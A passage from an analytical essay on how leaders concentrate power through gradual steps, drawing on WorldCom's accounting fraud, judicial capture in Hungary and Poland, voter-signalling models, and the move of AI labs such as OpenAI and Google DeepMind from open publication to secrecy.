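Suppose an employee who objects would suffer 10 units of harm, in risk to his job and standing, and each of ten steps does 3 units of harm. If he weighs one step at a time, he never objects, and the harm from the steps reaches 30 units. If he foresees all ten and is sure that an objection would stop them, he should object at the first. But if his objection has only a 20% chance of working, it prevents an expected 6 units of harm, which is less than the 10 he would suffer, so he and colleagues with the same doubts may keep quiet even if they foresee every step.

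The tactic works best against a vague commitment, since "don't go in the water" does not settle whether getting your feet wet counts. A precise rule helps, but nobody can write one for everything. Schelling also suggested having a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If staff sometimes made a fuss over something minor, a leader could not be sure that any step was small enough to go unchallenged.

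### How organisations draw people in

Schelling's theory explains why opponents let something happen. A lab leader would also need employees to do the work. Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, describe three processes that can turn wrongdoing into ordinary work for people who think of themselves as honest:

- **Institutionalization.** Someone in authority makes or permits a first corrupt decision. If it succeeds, the organisation builds it into its procedures and targets, and people repeat it without deciding anything.
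- **Rationalization.** People find accounts that excuse the act: they had no choice, nobody was really hurt, other companies do worse, or they owed it to their colleagues.
- **Socialization.** Newcomers learn to accept the practice. Rewards may change their attitude to it (cooptation), they may begin with minor acts (incrementalism), or they may do something wrong to escape a dilemma (compromise).

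Each process supports the others. People need fewer excuses for what has become routine, and an established group can pass its excuses on to newcomers. Only incrementalism requires small steps, so a leader who could not break a power grab into them would still have other ways to involve people. Unlike Vaughan's engineers, people who need an excuse usually have some idea that they are doing wrong.

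Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton's *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), which starts from the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, names three conditions that weaken moral restraint. Authorization lets people feel that whoever gave the order has made the moral choice for them. Routinization divides the act into tasks, so nobody is prompted to consider the whole. Dehumanization makes ordinary moral rules seem not to apply to the victims. Dehumanization may matter less in an office, where people can harm strangers without thinking about them.

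### WorldCom's false entries

WorldCom was an American telecommunications company with about 90,000 employees. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), the report of a special committee of new directors, found that WorldCom's finance staff made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries between 1999 and 2002. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had promised investors growth that the business could not deliver. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, directed the false accounting. His orders went through the controller, David Myers, and the director of general accounting, Buford Yates, to two mid-level accountants, Betty Vinson and Troy Normand.

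Most of the fraud involved line costs, the fees WorldCom paid to use other companies' networks. At first the accountants offset these costs with reserves, money set aside for future bills. When the reserves ran low, they kept line costs out of current expenses by recording them as capital spending, as though WorldCom had bought equipment.

The main entries were these:

| Quarter | Cut in reported line costs | Method | Response of staff |
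|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2000 | $828 million | Reserves, mostly set aside for other purposes | Vinson and Normand considered resigning |
| Q4 2000 | $797 million | Reserves, including $407 million for income tax | Senior tax staff found out in early 2001 and were concerned |
| Q1 2001 | $771 million | $544 million capitalized, the rest from a reserve | Myers and his staff thought it improper but complied |
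| Q2 2001 | $610 million | $560 million capitalized, $50 million moved to another expense | Staff in two other groups voiced concerns to each other |
| Q3 2001 | $743 million | All capitalized | The same groups had come to expect an entry |
| Q4 2001 | $941 million | $841 million capitalized, $100 million from a reserve | Several people refused; Vinson made the entry |
| Q1 2002 | $818 million | All capitalized | More people refused, including Normand; Vinson made the entry |

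The total for the fourth quarter of 2000 comes from *United States v. Ebbers* (2006), in which the Second Circuit appeals court upheld Ebbers's conviction. The SEC (2002) alleged "at least $407 million" for that quarter in its complaint against Vinson and Normand.

These steps were large. The first was more than three times $255 million, the largest reserve release that Beresford and colleagues describe for the previous quarter. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Normand* (2002), Sullivan and Myers gave the accountants no supporting documents and no proper business reason for the first one.

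### Why the accountants stayed

Vinson and Normand believed the October 2000 entries were wrong, and both wrote resignation letters, according to a Jackson Free Press interview about the fraud. Sullivan asked them to think of WorldCom as an aircraft carrier with planes in the air. Once all the planes had landed, they could leave if they still wanted to. Vinson later testified that Sullivan told them to "hang in there" and help him get through the quarter, according to Accounting Today's *WorldCom Accountants Take Stand in Ebbers Trial*.

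Their objection reached the chief executive. Myers testified that Ebbers apologised to him in a hallway and promised that they would never have to do it again, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Former WorldCom exec describes falsified records* (2005). The promise was believable because WorldCom lowered its earnings forecasts the next month. But in January the company was on course to miss the lower forecasts too, and Ebbers refused to reduce them again.

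The Las Vegas Sun's *Ex-WorldCom exec sentenced to five months in prison* reports Vinson's testimony that she would have lost her job if she had refused to make the entries. That fear was common at WorldCom, which was one of the largest and best-paying employers in its part of Mississippi. One manager in another group complied partly because losing his job might have endangered his immigration status. Others trusted Sullivan, whom *CFO Magazine* had honoured in 1998, and assumed he had found a loophole. WorldCom promoted both Vinson and Normand in January 2002.

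Vinson and Normand recognized the first large step as wrong, so premise 3, that no step looks alarming, was false for them. But they still went along with it. Sullivan and Ebbers persuaded them by presenting it as the last such step, not as a small one. An employee who believes that may reasonably decide that refusing one bad entry isn't worth losing a career. Vinson kept hoping that each transfer would be the last. In April 2002 Normand worked out from the company's financial plan that the transfers would have to continue all year. Now considering the whole series rather than only the next entry, he, Vinson and Yates agreed to make no more.

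Some of this testimony deserves caution, because Vinson had pleaded guilty and was helping the prosecution, and having early misgivings made her look better. She had also made an improper entry before October 2000, which may have been a smaller first step. That summer, the acting finance chief of a WorldCom subsidiary refused to release $50 million of reserves without an explanation, so Vinson booked the release at headquarters.

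Other employees fit premise 2 better. Angela Walter, a manager in general accounting, booked the $771 million entry without concern because she often made entries of $500 million to $1 billion without detailed support. But repetition had the opposite effect in two neighbouring departments, where staff began to worry at the second capitalization and to refuse at the fourth. One director said his doubts grew because he saw a pattern and nobody had given him any support for it.

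Refusals did not stop the entries at WorldCom, because someone else could always make them. When the head of wireless finance repeatedly refused to make an entry cutting her division's costs by $150 million, a manager at headquarters made it and later could not remember doing so. In Milgram's laboratory, by contrast, a firm refusal ended the session.

The fraud also provided a mechanism for premise 4 that doesn't depend on anyone's conscience. In early 2001 Myers told managers to bring line costs back to the share of revenue WorldCom had reported a year earlier, which false entries had lowered. Each false result set the target for the next quarter. Myers later told auditors that it was difficult to stop making the entries once they had started.

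### How internal audit found the fraud

WorldCom's internal auditors nearly found the entries in late 2001. A chart they received listed $2.3 billion of capital spending, about a third of the company's total, under "Corporate". An audit manager asked what the money was for. Somebody then removed most of the $2.3 billion from the chart, and the final report explained the change in a footnote. The team was studying spending in the field. It reported to Sullivan and did not want to seem to be prying into his affairs.

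Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, brought forward a follow-up audit in late May 2002, a month after Ebbers resigned. On 29 May a finance director told her team that part of a discrepancy came from "prepaid capacity", at roughly $800 million a quarter. Sullivan asked the auditors to wait until the third quarter. They carried on, and Gene Morse, a manager on the team, quickly found an entry in the computerised ledger because the amount was so large and round.

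On 17 June, Cooper and a colleague asked Vinson to explain the entries. She referred the two to Yates, who referred them to Myers. Myers said he had no support for the entries and would not invent any. WorldCom disclosed the fraud on 25 June and was bankrupt within a month. Ebbers received 25 years in prison. Vinson received five months in prison and five months of house arrest, and Normand received three years' probation, according to *Ex-WorldCom Accountant Gets Prison Time*.

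### Whether WorldCom was drift or design

WorldCom was a mixed case. Beresford and colleagues found that people considered it acceptable for general accounting to record hundreds of millions of dollars based on a phone call or an email. Sullivan and Myers could exploit that habit whether or not they had started it. Another change looked even more like drift. WorldCom had held reserves for 24 months in case a supplier sent a late bill. The accounting group cut this to 12 months in early 2000 and to 90 days later that year, and told the outside auditors each time. Some of the group thought 90 days was reasonable, but Beresford and colleagues traced at least the first change to pressure from headquarters.

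Sullivan seems to have improvised each quarter as the results came in, and there is little sign that he planned the whole sequence in advance. But the concealment was deliberate. Shortly before the outside auditors were due to examine the account that had held the $544 million from early 2001, one employee divided the sum into ten assets of exactly $54.4 million each. In September 2001 the budget group, acting on instructions, retroactively cut that year's line-cost budget by $2.7 billion. This lowered the baseline against which costs were compared, which kept anyone from noticing that they were suspiciously low.

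### The sincere leader

A leader may honestly believe that each step is necessary. In a two-page paper for the board in June 2002, Sullivan argued that WorldCom had leased extra capacity because it expected demand to multiply, and that it should count the cost only when the revenue arrived. Beresford and colleagues rejected this defense. The deferred sums were far larger than the cost of the unused capacity managers had identified, and their only consistent effect was to keep line costs at 42% of revenue. According to the Second Circuit, Sullivan had also told Ebbers in March 2001 that the plan "wasn't right." He may still have sincerely believed that the company needed time to recover, since people can believe a step is necessary while knowing it is improper.

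A chief executive might be convinced that a reckless rival is months behind, and that he needs tighter secrecy, fewer reviewers and sole authority over training to stay ahead. If he openly asks for all of this, it is neither drift nor engineered escalation, and staff can argue with him. If he makes each decision as it comes up and never considers their combined effect, it is drift. If he knows the combined effect, expects staff to object to it and asks for the changes one at a time for that reason, it is engineered escalation, even if his motives are good.

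Sincerity could make the last case harder to stop, because the leader would argue with conviction and employees who shared his fear of the rival would want to help. He might be right about the rival, but the concealment would work just as well if he were wrong, and it would prevent everyone else from checking.

Staff could ask such a leader to put a limit and an end date on his new powers in writing, much as Quinn advises the self-torturer to choose a stopping point in advance. A leader who had drifted into those powers without planning to would lose little by agreeing. The test is imperfect, because a dishonest leader can agree and then ask for an extension, and Ebbers's promise lasted only one quarter. An honest leader may also struggle to name an end date, because he may not know how long the race will last.

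### Why the remedies differ

Leaders can correct drift if they learn about it and want to, as NASA's chief engineer said he would have done. When the problem is drift, it makes sense to start by telling the people in charge, though this isn't always enough. The managers who kept waiving the launch constraint already knew about the problem.

Leaders who engineered an escalation already know about it, so reporting it to them only tells them which employees have noticed. WorldCom's leaders used such warnings to improve the concealment. When directors began asking about a programme that Sullivan and Ebbers used to inflate revenue, Ebbers had it left out of the next board presentation. When internal audit began a review of line costs in July 2001, Myers had an employee block the auditors' access to the relevant accounts. The same problem arises when drift starts unplanned, once a leader has decided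 to keep the advantage it brings.

Employees often cannot tell unplanned drift from escalation designed by leaders, so they need to be able to report either one to someone who can examine the records and overrule the leaders. WorldCom's policy sent complaints to managers, human resources or the legal department. Beresford and colleagues learned of only two complaints about accounting ethics that reached human resources. The company acted on neither, and both employees soon left. An outside reporting route would do little harm in a case of drift, beyond some embarrassment and perhaps resentment from leaders who had done nothing wrong.

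Cooper took her concerns to a director, Max Bobbitt, and to the company's new outside auditor, neither of whom reported to Sullivan. When Sullivan asked for a few more days before the board's audit committee heard about the entries, Bobbitt refused.

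## Officials and professionals who accommodated democratic backsliding

WorldCom's internal auditors could report to people outside the chief financial officer's control. A democracy has many more people who can check its leaders, including judges, prosecutors, civil servants and voters. Even so, elected leaders in several countries have weakened these checks over a period of years, usually through legal steps, while most of the professionals involved stayed in their jobs. Political scientists call this weakening of democratic institutions "democratic backsliding".

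### How leaders weaken checks by legal means

Executive coups, in which a president suddenly suspends the constitution to take unchecked power, have become rarer. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, counts five in the 1990s but only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. A slower method, which she calls executive aggrandizement, has become more common. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, through votes, referendums and lawful decrees. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum gave the president the power to name 14 of the 17 Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months the authorities had removed more than 3,000 judges.

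In *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls a system a Frankenstate if it is assembled from rules that are each reasonable, or at least normal somewhere, but do harm in combination. One of her examples is election districts. Her *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* explains that German law lets the size of districts deviate by up to 25%, which does little damage there because seats filled from party lists restore the balance between parties. Hungary adopted the 25% figure, so its government could cite Germany when critics objected to the districts. But Hungary combined it with an Italian rule that gives extra seats to the winner, and ended up with one of the most disproportionate systems in Europe.

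An AI company could defend its rules in the same way. Some respectable companies give a founder majority voting control, some forbid teams from discussing their projects with each other, and some let one executive approve a release. If a company had all three rules, an employee who compared each one with practice elsewhere would find nothing unusual.

### Hungary after 2010

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in parliament. A two-thirds majority could amend the constitution, so Orbán could legally change any law in the country.

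The Fidesz government began with the Constitutional Court, which it took three years to capture. In 2010 it changed the nomination rules so that it no longer needed other parties' agreement, and it took away most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. In 2011 it raised the number of judges from 11 to 15. It also allowed individuals to complain directly to the court about violations of their rights, which would bring in many more cases. According to *Autocratic Legalism*, a later essay by Scheppele, critics could not tell whether the new judges were there to control the court or to help with its workload.

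Hungary's new constitution, passed with only the governing parties' votes, took effect on 1 January 2012. On the same day, the compulsory retirement age for judges fell from 70 to 62. The government said it was bringing judges into line with other public employees and making room for younger lawyers. About 270 judges, roughly a tenth of the total, had to leave within a year. Because senior judges usually ran the courts, the change also opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. Tünde Handó, who headed the new National Judicial Office and was married to a Fidesz member of the European Parliament, had the power to fill many of these posts.

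Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down the retirement rule in July 2012, but its decision did not reinstate any judges. On 6 November the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the sudden change was unlawful age discrimination. It did not rule on judicial independence, because the European Commission had brought the case under employment law. In 2013 parliament complied by phasing in a retirement age of 65 over ten years and offering the judges reinstatement or compensation. Former court presidents could return to their leadership posts only if the posts were still vacant, so Hungary could obey the EU court's ruling and keep most of the new leadership.

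Voters removed Orbán in April 2026. In New England Review's *Gábor Attila Tóth and Ellen Hinsey in Dialogue*, Tóth, a constitutional scholar, describes the changes under Orbán as "interconnected elements of an autocratic system" rather than isolated defects. According to the European Center for Populism Studies' *Prof. Scheppele’s Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele wants the new government to reform the Constitutional Court, restore judicial checks and change the election law. Fidesz had altered all three during its first term.

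### What Hungarian judges and civil servants did

A few objected early, including András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, who publicly criticised the retirement rule and other reforms. Parliament then renamed the court and required its president to have five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. This excluded Baka, whose 17 years at the European Court of Human Rights did not count. He lost the presidency three and a half years early. In 2016 the human rights court ruled that Hungary had violated his freedom of expression, but he did not get the post back.

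Some of the retired judges sued, while most serving judges kept working. In 2019 a council elected by judges asked parliament to dismiss Handó, and parliament refused. Judges and court staff demonstrated in Budapest in February 2025, almost 15 years after Orbán took office.

Judges had reasons to keep quiet. The new court presidents influenced assignments and promotions, and Baka's case showed the risk of speaking up. Civil servants had even less protection. A 2010 law let ministries dismiss them without giving a reason, and after the Constitutional Court struck it down, parliament allowed dismissal for losing a superior's confidence.

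The changes were also lawful, because parliament had followed the correct procedure for amending the constitution. Scheppele calls this a "constitutional coup", in which the government never does anything formally illegal. Since a judge's job is to apply the law that parliament has passed, a judge who refused to cooperate would have looked like the one breaking the rules.

Judges could tell themselves that they did more good by staying, and sometimes they were probably right. A judge who resigned in protest at the forced retirements would have given Handó another vacancy to fill. But by staying, judges also helped the courts look normal. It was hard to say when they should have left, because governments routinely change retirement ages.

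Nobody can say how much each of these reasons mattered, because people who keep quiet seldom record why. Researchers mostly infer their motives from the incentives they faced.

The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit), complain (voice), or stay and put up with it. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, later used the term "guerrilla government" for officials who stay and secretly work against their superiors. In one of her cases, wildlife officials in Nevada quietly worked with environmental groups and reporters to obtain water for wetlands that their agencies were neglecting.

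Quiet obstruction is safer than open protest, but from the outside it looks like compliance. Ten judges who are each slowing the same reform may all believe they are alone and never discover that together they could have refused it openly.

### Mayer's interviews in Germany

The most quoted account of living through such a process is *They Thought They Were Free* (1955), by the American journalist Milton Mayer. In the early 1950s Mayer spent a year in a German university town and interviewed ten ordinary men who had joined the Nazi Party. The book's famous passage comes from a language scholar who was not one of the ten but was Mayer's colleague at the university. "Each act, each occasion, is worse than the last, but only a little worse," he told Mayer. He had waited for one great shock that would unite everyone in resistance, and it never came. He also said he had been unsure what would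 happen next and afraid that colleagues would call him an alarmist.

This account supports nearly every part of the argument about small steps, but the speaker was recalling events several years after the war, and he had a strong reason to remember a process in which no decent person could have known when to act. The events of 1933 were also much less gradual than he suggests. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January. By the end of March he could make laws without parliament, in April the government began dismissing Jews and political opponents from the civil service, and by mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party. A university teacher would have seen colleagues lose their jobs that spring.

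A chemical engineer gave Mayer an account that fits the argument less well, because he recognized the breakpoint and complied anyway. In 1935 his employer, a defence plant, required him to swear an oath of loyalty to Hitler. He opposed the regime and had a day to think about it. He took the oath to keep his job and because he thought he could help people if he stayed. He later hid people in his home, but he told Mayer that taking the oath had been wrong, because the regime might have failed if people with his advantages had refused in large numbers.

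### Why opponents might reasonably wait

Citizens and officials may hesitate even if their sense of what is normal has not changed. Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2025), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, present a model in which people who firmly oppose authoritarianism keep an aspiring autocrat in office because they can't tell what he intends.

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a simplified version. The incumbent is either an ideologue, who only wants to change policy, or a closet autocrat, who also wants power for its own sake. Voters believe there is a probability *p* that he is an autocrat. He proposes an institutional reform of size *r*, which lets him move policy by up to *r*, and both types would move it the full amount. Voters want policy to move by *b*. If they replace him, policy stays at zero.

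Voters lose the square of the distance between the policy they want and the policy they get. If the incumbent turns out to be an autocrat, they lose a further *r*². Their expected losses are therefore:

keep him: (*r* − *b*)² + *p* × *r*²

replace him: *b*²

Voters do at least as well by keeping him as by replacing him whenever *r* is no larger than 2*b*/(1 + *p*). Suppose *b* is 0.3 and voters see a 10% chance that he is an autocrat. They will then accept any reform up to about 0.55. If he proposes 0.54, they lose 9 points by replacing him (with losses multiplied by 100). If they keep him, they lose 6 points if he is an ideologue and 35 if he is an autocrat, or 8.7 on average. They therefore keep him, although one time in ten they would have done much better by replacing him.

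Voters also cannot tell from the reform whether the leader is an ideologue or an autocrat. An ideologue would ask for as much as voters will accept, and an autocrat can hide by asking for the same. Voters could expose an autocrat by setting the limit on reform so low that he would not bother to stay under it, but they would then give up much of the policy change they wanted.

Enthusiasm for the leader's goals makes a large difference. If *b* is 0.5 instead of 0.3, equally suspicious voters accept a reform of up to 0.91. Many AI lab employees joined because they believe in the company's mission, and they may approve a dangerous concentration of authority because it would also help an honest chief executive carry out that mission.

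*Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (Nalepa 2020) describes how Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) presented its attack on the courts after 2015 as the removal of judges left over from communism. The complaint had some basis, because Polish courts had blocked earlier attempts to vet judges for collaboration with the communist regime. Nalepa found in survey data that people could be strongly committed to the rule of law and still approve of PiS. A survey experiment in Poland by Chiopris and colleagues also supported their model.

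Voters who wait until they are sure about a leader may by then have lost the means to remove him. In a model by Zhaotian Luo and Adam Przeworski, which Grillo and colleagues also review, each act of subversion raises the chance that the incumbent will keep power even after voters turn against him.

Voters may doubt a government insider who warns them about a leader. In *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* (University of Chicago), Luo distinguishes backsliding by stealth, which people do not see, from backsliding under cover of an excuse, which they see but cannot interpret. In the second case, they have to judge the critic's motives as well as the leader's. Employees who hear a colleague accuse the chief executive would face the same problem, particularly if the colleague had just been passed over for promotion.

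These models concern voters, who share the benefits of a policy they like. A judge or an engineer also risks his career by objecting, which gives him a further reason to wait. The models suggest that even an employee who remembers every step and compares it with a fixed baseline still needs evidence of whether the leader is honest, such as whether he agrees to a limit that an honest leader could easily accept.

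### An experiment on the order of violations

Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, tested whether gradual escalation protects a leader. In January 2024, 4,234 American adults read about a fictional state governor who shared their policy views and their party, if they had one. In the story, the governor took six actions, three months apart. After each action, participants said whether they would vote to remove him in a recall election.

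One group of participants saw the governor commit six violations of democratic principles in order of increasing severity. The first was barring election officials from accepting money from non-partisan charities, and the last was proposing to abolish the bipartisan election commission so that his own party could control elections. A second group saw the same actions in reverse order, and a third saw them in a jumbled order. A fourth group saw him do six things that were unpopular but not undemocratic, such as vetoing a bill.

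Starting small delayed opposition. After the first action, 30% of those who saw the mildest violation voted to remove the governor, compared with 52% of those who saw the worst. After two actions, the figures were about 46% and 68%. However, steady escalation worked no better than the jumbled order, which began with a violation of medium severity, so the governor apparently gained only from not opening with his worst act.

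By the sixth action, about 81% of people had voted at least once to remove the governor, whatever the order of the violations. This counts against premise 2, because people who judged each step only against the last should have tolerated the rising sequence much more. Yeung suggests that some people may have added up the violations and acted when the total became too high, as the cumulative-sum test does. Not all of the 81% were reacting to threats to democracy, though, since 60% also voted to remove the governor who was merely unpopular.

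The experiment made resistance unusually easy. Participants risked nothing by voting in a survey, the governor could not interfere with the recall, and each violation was described neutrally, without his excuses. The series also took minutes instead of 15 months, which left little time for anyone's sense of what was normal to shift. The violations didn't differ much in severity either. In an earlier survey, people had rated the mildest at 50 and the worst at 68 on a scale from 0 to 100.

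The results also count against Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato's theory that a leader can shock people first and then win support by being less extreme than they feared. Most participants had voted Yeung's governor out before he moved on to milder violations.

### Polish judges who resisted step by step

Professionals do sometimes resist gradual change. After PiS won the 2015 election, it took control of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and then turned to the ordinary courts. In July 2017 parliament passed three bills to reshape the judiciary. The president vetoed two of them after large protests, but PiS passed revised versions that December.

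In 2018 a Polish law lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, much as Hungary had done. It affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose constitutional term ran until 2020. She said she was still in office and came to work the next morning while supporters cheered outside. In October the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to let the judges keep serving while it considered the case, and they returned to work. In June 2019 it ruled that Poland had violated judicial independence, an issue its judgment on Hungary had not addressed.

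Other judges organised through their professional associations, asked the EU court for rulings and gave interviews. The government responded by bringing disciplinary cases, suspending some judges for long periods and passing a 2020 law that made it easier to punish judges who questioned the changes. In January 2020 thousands of people, including judges from across Europe, marched through Warsaw in support. PiS lost power in 2023, but its successors have struggled to undo the changes.

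Polish judges had advantages that their Hungarian colleagues lacked. PiS did not have the two-thirds majority it needed to rewrite the constitution, so judges could point to a text that was still in force. They had also watched Hungary, so when a Polish minister proposed a lower retirement age for judges, they could compare the proposal with what had happened in Budapest six years earlier, and not just with the previous Polish reform. This probably helped them recognize the proposal as part of a takeover. Strong associations and a sympathetic court abroad then made it easier to resist.

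### Two sudden orders

If gradual change weakens resistance, sudden breaches should provoke it, and two recent cases fit this prediction fairly well.

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law. Soldiers flew to the National Assembly and broke in through its windows. Members of parliament climbed fences to get inside, and about two and a half hours after the announcement they voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon complied before dawn. One senior Justice Ministry official resigned that night rather than help carry out the decree. Many soldiers and police officers went to the Assembly as ordered but moved slowly and avoided using much force. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the half-hearted conduct of soldiers and police.

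South Korea's declaration of martial law was plainly a breakpoint, and it failed partly because it was so sudden. The constitution also gave parliament a simple way to end martial law, and enough members reached the chamber to use it. And South Koreans remembered the military government of the 1980s, so they knew what martial law could lead to.

In the American case, the Justice Department's acting second-in-command, Emil Bove, told federal prosecutors in New York in February 2025 to drop a corruption case against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. The acting US attorney, Danielle Sassoon, refused and resigned. She wrote to the attorney general that she could not in good faith ask a court to dismiss the charges, and described what she saw as an offer by Adams's lawyers to help with immigration enforcement in return for dismissal. Bove moved the case to Washington, where several more officials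 resigned. At least seven prosecutors left within a few days. This single order required a lawyer to sign a request to a judge, so nobody could treat their own part as a minor technical task.

Bove still got his signature. According to news reports, he gathered the remaining lawyers in the department's public corruption unit and gave them about an hour to find someone willing to sign, and a veteran prosecutor agreed in order to protect the others. But the resignations drew attention to the request. In April the judge closed the case permanently, despite the department's request to keep the option of refiling the charges. The department could have used that option to pressure Adams.

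Neither case shows that the same people would have accepted the same outcome in small steps, since nobody tried that. The German chemical engineer also faced a sudden demand, and he gave in. A power grab is much easier to recognize when there is a clear break, but people who recognize it may still need someone else, such as a parliament or a judge, to make their refusal effective.

### How a company differs from a state

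An AI company's employees can leave more easily than most officials can. A Hungarian judge who resigned could not do the same job for another employer, whereas an experienced AI researcher can often find another job within weeks. Employees therefore risk less by refusing, and their threats to leave carry some weight. But Hirschman argued that easy exit can weaken protest from within, because the people who care most are often the first to go. A chief executive might be glad to see them leave, particularly if AI systems could do their work.

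The law gives company employees who stay and refuse much less support than it gives soldiers, judges and prosecutors. Soldiers in many countries have a duty to disobey clearly criminal orders. Judges swear to uphold a constitution, and prosecutors owe duties to the court that their superiors cannot cancel. An ordinary employee has no comparable oath and must generally follow lawful instructions. Most steps that concentrate authority inside a company are lawful, because chief executives are supposed to have authority and were not elected to share it. Sassoon could tell her superiors that her duties as a lawyer prevented her from signing, but an engineer who refuses to give the chief executive sole access to a model may have nothing to cite except a company policy, which the chief executive may be able to change.

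## The move from open publication to secrecy at AI labs

Over about ten years, the leading AI companies have gone from publishing most of their research to withholding much of it. They announced many of these changes and explained them, so the record shows whether people noticed each step and whether noticing made any difference.

### From OpenAI's promise to the GPT-4 report

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world.

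OpenAI's leaders expected early on that it would become less open. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after its launch, research director Ilya Sutskever emailed his co-founders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Elon Musk replied, "Yup". Sutskever added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI later released the email during a legal dispute with Musk (UPI, 2024). It had already made the expectation public in April 2018, writing in its Charter, a statement of its principles, that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing".

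The first big step came in February 2019 with the language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people could use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model and its training code and data. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. In May it began a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and sharing the largest with selected partners first. It released the full model that November. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that the process had helped it anticipate misuse and was worth repeating.

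OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3. Instead, in June 2020 it began letting approved customers send text to the model and get text back through an interface. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such a large model themselves, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused it.

OpenAI stopped publishing basic technical facts when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training data and methods, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason, and that safety would become an important one as models grew more capable. In another interview that week, he said "Flat out, we were wrong" about the company's earlier openness.

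| What OpenAI made public | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Training data | Described | Described | "Publicly available" and licensed data, with no details |
| The weights themselves | Released in stages over nine months | Withheld | Withheld |
| Safety information | A short discussion of misuse | A model card | A longer system card |

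A model card or system card describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks remain. This is the only kind of information in the table that increased.

OpenAI's reasons for secrecy changed. It withheld GPT-2 over concerns about misuse, gave money as its first reason for keeping GPT-3 closed, and listed competition before safety when it withheld details of GPT-4. An employee could have accepted the misuse argument in 2019 without agreeing to keep secrets from commercial rivals.

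### Google DeepMind and the state of disclosure in 2026

Google DeepMind had a strong tradition of open research. Google researchers published the 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most language models since. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind now delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and required several approvals before publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

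Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. That is more worrying than the delay, because an unflattering test result mainly helps people judge a model, rather than helping rivals copy it as a training method would. The evidence comes from interviews with seven current and former scientists, and outsiders could not check the rules because DeepMind had not published them.

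Safety documents were sometimes late too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a model card was "forthcoming", but had not published one a week later. OpenAI had released Deep Research weeks before publishing its system card. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

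OpenAI has also moved some way back towards openness. In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model openly, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about sharing its models, though not all of his colleagues agreed, according to Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They've Been on the Wrong Side*. That August, OpenAI released the weights of two models, though not of its best ones. Competition, which had been the reason for secrecy in 2023, this time encouraged openness.

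California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to disclose some information since January 2026. They must publish a safety framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report before giving outsiders access to a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of serious incidents and assessments of the risks from models used inside the company, as Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, though the office publishes anonymised annual summaries, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The risk assessments are also confidential.

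By 2026, outsiders could read far more about a leading model's risks than they could in 2019, but far less about how the company had built it.

### Restricted projects inside the labs

Labs also keep secrets from their own staff. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI used "information tenting", which limits knowledge of sensitive algorithms and new products to people cleared for each project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only people cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space. Dario Amodei said in a 2023 interview that few Anthropic employees knew about any one of the company's most valuable methods for making training more efficient, and very few knew about all of them. He compared this to the way intelligence agencies divide up secrets.

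Labs became more secretive mainly to prevent theft. A stolen training method can save a rival months of work, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. Poor security could also let a government or criminal group with worse intentions than the lab's leaders obtain a dangerous system.

Unlike the structural secrecy Vaughan found at NASA, the compartments at AI labs are deliberate. Whoever decides who has access may only want to keep out spies, but the same restrictions can also keep out a colleague who would have objected to the work.

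### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

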